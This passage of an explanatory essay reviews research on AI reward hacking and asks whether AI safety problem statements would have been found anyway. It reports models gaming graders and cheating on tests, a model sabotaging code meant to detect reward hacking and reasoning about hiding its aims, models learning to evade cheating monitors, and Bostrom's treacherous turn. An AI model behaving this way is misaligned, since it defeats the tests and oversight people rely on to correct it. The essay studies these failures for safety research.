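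### Whether it worsens with capability

The evidence on capability is mixed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on flawed rewards. In one traffic simulation, where the reward was the cars' average speed, a large enough neural network kept cars waiting on an on-ramp so that those on the highway could go faster. In several cases, more capable agents earned more reward but did worse at what the designers wanted, and the change was sometimes abrupt.

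However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did not find this pattern when they compared two sizes of language model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained each model on an imperfect score, then judged its answers by a better one. The gap between the two scores was about the same for both models. Developers can also reduce the problem. Anthropic said in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to exploit shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them.

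The amount of training may matter independently of a model's size. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often. This suggests that training on rewards can teach a model to act according to how it expects to be graded, though it does not show how far safety training would counteract this.

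*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this kind of training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

Varied training can plausibly favor a general habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a model practices 10,000 times, spread evenly across 10 environments. Training can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them about 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to 10, while training can reinforce the general habit in all 10,000 attempts either way. The same reasoning applies to useful general habits, such as checking one's work, so varied training need not make a model worse overall.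 Varied training was also the remedy that helped in CoinRun.

### Whether systems resist correction

The most direct experiment on this claim is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early and falsely signal success. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating.

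The model learned to cheat, as expected, but at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about hiding its real aims to look safe. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

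The sabotage is closer to resistance than anything the older communities observed, because it would have made the cheating harder to detect. But the researchers had created favorable conditions for it by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks. When they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The link between cheating and sabotage therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model learns to regard cheating as wrong.

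METR describes another way correction could fail, in which a developer has a second model watch for cheating and penalizes the first model whenever it is caught. As with human supervisors, training then favors whatever the monitor misses. OpenAI had already found that models under this kind of pressure sometimes learned to cheat in less detectable ways. A model can evade correction without planning to, as Ofria's organisms did.

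METR recommends closing the loophole in the scoring program instead of punishing the model. That should work for a test with few loopholes. But in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, every new rule pushed the search toward subtler loopholes, and the process did not stabilize.

For now, cheating is often easy to see. In a trial with OpenAI, METR wrote a program to look for signs of cheating in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR reviewed the 15 most suspicious cases and found that o3's reasoning about cheating largely matched what its final output described. This is evidence against the idea that o3 was hiding its intentions.

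### The dispute over catastrophic harm

No experiment has shown that reward hacking leads to irreversible, large-scale harm. METR considers the cheating it saw fairly benign, since the programs usually fail in ways a user would notice. It thinks the most likely direct problem is that reward hacking makes safety research harder to automate. Success in ordinary AI research is often easy to measure, for example by how fast a program runs, while success in safety research is not. Models that game unclear standards could therefore speed up ordinary AI research more than safety research. METR's larger concern is that training that rewards cheating may also reward scheming.

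Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard the catastrophic version as speculative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a company will not give a system control over anything important until it has performed reliably in less important work. A machine that took its instructions as literally as Bostrom's smile-maker would fail long before it was given that control.

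This argument works well against the simplest stories about literal-minded machines, but less well against the recent experiments. o3 understood what its users wanted and cheated anyway, so common sense is not enough to prevent the failure. Bostrom's treacherous turn also involves a system that passes its early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this kind of deception has mostly been seen in the laboratory, and that developers have found ways to detect and reduce it.

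Other critics are more concerned about what people neglect while they discuss catastrophe. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for a paper on the dangers of large language models, responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored present ones, including exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also held that these harms come from the choices of people and corporations. Those choices can be harder to see when people talk about powerful machines as if they acted alone. The health software fits this criticism because a company chose the faulty label.

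Defenders of the larger claim reply that waiting for proof makes sense only when people can recover from the first failure. They also point out that present and future harms can share a cause. Developers who learn to check whether a score measures what they want could help patients now and make more capable systems safer later. But problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A better label helped the health software, while MacDiarmid and colleagues had to deal with a model that sabotaged the tools for finding its faults.

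*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions and did not test whether governments, funders or researchers with limited money and time would neglect one kind of harm for the other.

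## Whether problem statements are replaceable

Even if several communities independently recognized the same problem, concluding that someone would have stated it anyway means assuming that a finding with several discoverers would still have been made if any one of them had been absent. This is plainly true of Neptune, because Le Verrier's calculation didn't depend on Adams's. For a finding picked at random, it depends on how many people are looking and how long they have.

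### How often scientists find the same thing

Sociologists first studied whether discoveries are replaceable by listing those that several people had made independently. Merton's list had 264 cases, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). The largest, by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, has 1,434 and took a decade of searching by hand. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that such lists only prove that multiple discovery is possible. Nobody who compiled them also counted the discoveries made by only one person.

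To estimate a rate, researchers have to start from a whole population of scientists or findings. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom did this by surveying American scientists, and reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60% had at least once seen another scientist publish their discovery first. According to Clancy, the survey covered 1,947 academics in 1966, and only 1.2% said another scientist had already published first on their current project. If the typical respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

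The two figures are compatible because a scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk of losing a race, has a 64% chance of losing at least one.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit each finished model in a shared database, usually in confidence until they publish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to identify teams that had raced without seeing each other's results. The losing teams were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations. The table compares this field with the others that Clancy reviews.

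| Population | Measure of multiple discovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists, 1966 | Risk of losing the race on one project | About 2.5% |
| Proteins, 1999–2017 | More than one team working independently on the same or a closely related protein | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introducing the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Official disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |

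The third row is closest to the subject here. A new term in evolutionary medicine usually came from someone seeing a use for an idea from another field, much as Amodei and colleagues did with covariate shift. The 5.6% figure is probably too high, because some papers that shared a term may also have shared an author.

Important findings have more discoverers than average. Proteins that several teams had worked on drew 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) argues that the most promising projects attract the most competitors. In its data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that if people can see in advance that an idea will matter, someone else would probably have discovered it too. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterward depend more on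 a single discoverer.

When a problem statement succeeds, researchers see that the problem matters and many start working on it, so any single solution becomes replaceable. The statement itself is hard to replace only if few people could have seen the problem's importance beforehand. In AI safety, at least some people could have, since Norbert Wiener had connected badly chosen objectives with catastrophe by 1960.

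### The chance that nobody else finds it

Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain discovery. On average, one of them will make it. If that person had gone into another career, the chance that none of the other 999 would make it is 0.999 to the power of 999, or about 37%.

When many people each have a small, independent chance, the number who succeed follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody else succeeds is then about

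e^(−m)

where *m* is the average number of independent finders and *e* is about 2.718. The figures below are illustrations, because nobody knows *m* for any problem in AI safety.

| Average number of finders (*m*) | Nobody finds it | One finder | Two or more | Singletons as a share of findings made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 77% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 31% |
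| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 3% |

The average depends on how many people are searching. If only 100 of the 1,000 researchers work on the problem, *m* falls to 0.1 and the chance that nobody solves it rises to 90%. Merton warned funders that supporting only one team per problem to avoid duplication could make a discovery "anything but inevitable".

In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, Simonton (2018) uses the Poisson distribution to argue against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. If they were, most would have many independent discoverers. But discoveries with one discoverer outnumber all those with two or more, and discoveries with exactly two outnumber those with three or more. In the model, discoveries with one discoverer outnumber the rest only if *m*, the average number of discoverers per potential discovery, is below about 1.26, which leaves at least a 28% chance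 that nobody else would make a given discovery.

Simonton does not think this supports the lone-genius explanation of discovery. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his papers, describes a 1979 analysis of 579 multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the pattern best, followed by the spirit of the times, and genius explained it least well.

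The 28% may well be too high because, as Ogburn saw, people have no reason to repeat a discovery once it is widely known. Simonton himself reports that the average gap between duplicate discoveries shrank from about 86 years in the 16th century to about 2 years in the 20th, and attributes this to faster communication. Models that include such effects can produce the same numbers of doublets and triplets but imply different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody ever makes.

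Simonton's lists also contain doubtful multiples. Chester Moor Hall designed a lens that removed colored fringes and kept it secret. John Dollond patented the same invention thirty years later, but he had heard about Hall's lens indirectly and so knew it was possible. Newton and Leibniz, the standard example, produced very different versions of calculus, and Simonton thinks Newton's held back English mathematics for over a century. Removing such cases would lower the estimate of *m*.

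Li and colleagues dispute that the number of finders per discovery follows a Poisson distribution. In four datasets, including Merton's and Simonton's, they found a long tail, meaning that discoveries with many finders are more common than that distribution predicts. Even so, they believe their results support Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable.

They built one of the four datasets themselves, from 12,564 highly cited papers that had each displaced an older one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as potential multiples. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reformulated Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof. In 1953, two papers, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, replaced an incorrect model of DNA. These two papers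 are a poor example of independence, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

Their method can also miss real multiples. It relies on an index that runs from −1 to 1, which Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) examined in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, later authors who cite both appear to be relying on older work. In an extreme case, that citation moves a paper's score from 1 to −1.

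A long tail is weaker support for inevitability than Li and colleagues suggest, because it can arise when a few ideas have many finders and most have hardly any. Suppose half of all ideas average 3.9 finders and the other half average 0.1. The overall average is 2, for which the simple model gives a 14% chance that nobody finds a given idea. The actual chance is 46%, almost entirely because of the ideas in the second half.

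The mathematical theory of branching processes, which describes how a population of things that multiply grows or dies out, is an extreme case of the repeated discovery described in the first half. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the theory to Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine-Augustin Cournot in the 1840s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson found it again in the 1870s while studying how surnames disappear, and others came to it through genetics, polymer chemistry and nuclear chain reactions. The paper counts six rediscoveries by the 1940s. Separate fields similarly kept finding that scores get exploited, and the history of branching processes shows that people can keep rediscovering a result for a century without forming one field.

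### Time and deadlines

Even if someone would eventually find an idea, they may find it too late. Clancy uses the risk of being scooped to estimate how long it would take someone else to finish a project if the original researcher dropped it. If the chance that someone else finishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, which he considers plausible for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%.

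This assumes that the yearly chance never changes. It could rise as neighboring questions get answered, or fall as people lose interest. On the same assumption, the chance that nobody rediscovers an idea within *t* years is

e^(−r × t)

where *r* is the yearly rate of rediscovery. At a rate of 0.1, the average wait is ten years. The chance of no rediscovery is 61% after 5 years and 5% after 30. These numbers are also illustrations, but they show why a defender of problem statements can accept that rediscovery is nearly certain in the long run.

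Whether a problem statement is replaceable depends on whether there is a deadline. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI system will arrive in ten years, and researchers need five years to get from a clear statement of the problem to a usable remedy. Somebody then has to state the problem within five years. Without the person who would have stated it now, there is a 61% chance that the statement comes too late. If the system is 30 years away, that chance falls to 8%.

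Actual delays between independent discoveries vary widely. Simonton cites a study in which a fifth of multiples were complete within one year, while more than a third took ten years or longer. No single rate of rediscovery fits both figures, because a rate high enough to complete a fifth in the first year would leave only about 11% incomplete after ten. Some ideas must have been far easier to rediscover than others. The study also covers only discoveries that somebody did repeat, so it leaves out the longest delays.

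The First World War was a rough test of what happens when research communities can't read each other's work. Scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers largely lost access to each other's journals, and citations between the two sides fell by 85%. According to the research Clancy reviews, the titles of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year until the war ended, which suggests that they were working on increasingly different subjects rather than making the same discoveries in parallel.

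Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent 20 years asking American colleagues about a problem that none of them could solve. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems.

This is evidence against assuming that separate communities will converge. It also fits poorly with the view that problems are scarcer than solutions, since Diaconis had the problem all along and his community lacked the answer.

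### How the seven cases were selected

This history includes these seven cases because more than one community noticed each failure, so they cannot show how often that happens. If 100 problems had an average of one independent finder each, then under a Poisson model about 37 would have no finder, 37 would have one and 26 would have several. A historian who studied only those 26 would conclude that problems always have more than one finder, although a new problem of the same kind would have a 37% chance of going unnoticed.

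A fairer test would start from a list of safety problems. All five problems on the 2016 list had some precedent elsewhere, which is better evidence for replaceability than the seven cases alone. But Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that machine learning researchers could start working on immediately, and such problems are likely to resemble ones already studied. A list that began with systems hiding their aims might have had fewer precedents.

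Merton's hypothesis does not help correct for this. Under it, a multiple counts as confirmation and a singleton counts as a multiple that somebody forestalled, so hardly any record could count as evidence against it. Merton seems to have been aware of this, as *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

The Poisson model also assumes that finders work independently, but their discoveries often have a common cause. Lauro Langosco and Jack Koch separately thought of demonstrating goal misgeneralization after a 2019 paper had made the underlying distinction explicit. If either had worked on something else, the other would probably have done the experiment. Without the 2019 paper, perhaps neither would have. Multiples of this kind show that the people who followed up an idea were replaceable, but they don't show whether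 the person who supplied it was.

The most important gap in the argument is between noticing a failure and stating it as a general risk. Suppose that an average of ten communities notice some failure, and that each has a 1 in 10 chance of going on to describe it as a danger that will grow with AI. The chance that nobody notices the failure is about 1 in 22,000, but the chance that nobody states the general risk is 37%, because on average only one community does. So even if ten communities independently reported a failure, the general problem statement may have depended on a single person.

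The real proportion is unknown, but the cases suggest it is small, since few communities outside AI safety generalized the problem beyond their own kind of system. But Wiener, Good and Omohundro each supplied a large part of the general argument, though later writers could draw on earlier ones.

### Wentworth's case for seeking singletons

In a 2024 LessWrong post, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth urged researchers to take inspiration from discoveries nobody else was close to making. He accepted that multiples help show which parts of history were predictable, but complained that there were long lists of multiples and no lists of the discoveries he had in mind. He asked readers for examples.

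Readers suggested Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift about half a century before geologists accepted it, and Barbara McClintock, who found in the 1940s that some genes move around on their chromosomes. Most biologists dismissed her explanation until molecular evidence confirmed it decades later. If Wentworth is right, safety researchers should prefer problems that their colleagues do not yet see as problems, and being the first to state such a problem clearly is a good way to have an unusual effect.

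Gregor Mendel's case is a problem for this advice. Mendel worked out the basic laws of heredity from experiments on peas in 1865, but the work had little effect. In 1900, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each arrived at the same laws within a few weeks of one another. Mendel was 35 years ahead, yet biology seems to have advanced at about the pace it would have without him.

The example suggests that a discovery's neglect is a poor sign of its impact. The clearest evidence that nobody else was close to a discovery is that it lay unused for decades, but an unused discovery changes little in that time. The same is true, at least in part, of Wegener's and McClintock's discoveries.

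Kroeber drew a stronger conclusion from Mendel's case, writing that the laws were discovered in 1900 because they "infallibly must have been discovered then". Simonton points out that this cannot be right, since Mendel had already discovered them in 1865. Mendel was not working in a more advanced scientific culture either, because Tschermak, one of the rediscoverers in 1900, was also Austrian, and his grandfather had taught Mendel botany. The difference in 1900 was at least partly the audience.

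A weaker form of Wentworth's advice still holds. The best target would be a discovery that nobody else is near but that others can use as soon as they hear of it. General relativity may be an example, since the physicists who came closest to it were following Einstein's own work. A small lead can also matter if important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, because making one a year early then brings every later one forward by a year.

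A problem statement is usable when other people have the means to study the problem. Wiener's 1960 article is AI safety's closest parallel to Mendel's work on peas, because there were hardly any learning machines on which to test its argument. More than 40 years passed before anything like a research community formed around the subject.

### The delay before organized work

The dates of the seven cases are also evidence. Sims described his falling creatures 22 years before the 2016 list presented exploited scores as a research problem for AI safety, and Bainbridge published her paper 33 years before the list. Lenat described the self-crediting rule 18 years before Yudkowsky turned it into an argument about the future of humanity.

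People who value problem statements take these gaps as proof that the problems were easy to notice but few people stated them. Dozens of researchers in evolutionary computation saw programs exploit flaws in how they were scored, told the story at conferences and fixed the scoring. They had enough evidence for a general account, but nobody had written one. Soon after somebody did, others built test environments around the same problems.

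On the other reading, the delay was reasonable. When a simulated creature fell over, the researcher lost only an afternoon, so a field organized around such failures in 1994 would have prevented little harm. The problem became urgent once AI systems were capable enough for their cheating to matter. Researchers then took it up, and would have done so whatever it was called.

How quickly other communities responded supports the second reading. Spam and undetected submarines were already causing people serious harm, and organized work on both problems followed within a few years.

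Adversarial examples are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because two groups reported closely related findings in the same year and only the later paper started a rush of research. That paper probably drew more attention because its findings were surprising and, as Goodfellow argued, because of its timing.

Wiener's article also suggests that more than a problem statement was missing, because it provided one and little happened. A defender of the opposite view could fairly reply that Wiener warned of a danger without dividing it into problems a graduate student could start working on. But that narrows the claim, because the scarce contribution would then be a workable research agenda, and nobody could have written a good one in 1960.

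The urgency reading also has a weakness, because the 2016 list came before the problems were urgent. By 2025 reward hacking was hard to miss. Sakana, METR and the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve had all run into it, and any of them might have written a general account if none had existed.

This suggests that the 2016 statement of reward hacking brought the general account forward by at most about nine years, and probably by less, since others were already collecting examples in 2018. Reward hacking persists in current models, so the head start did not produce a reliable cure. Its value must lie in the methods and habits of testing that researchers developed in the meantime, though nobody has measured how much those helped.

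Some safety problems are easier to discover by observation than others. Reward hacking became easier to notice as systems improved, so people rediscovered it more often over time. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, so engineers would have nothing to notice beforehand and somebody would have to think of the failure before seeing it. Many people stumbled on cheating programs, biased labels and inattentive pilots, but that is very weak evidence about how many of them would have thought of the treacherous turn.
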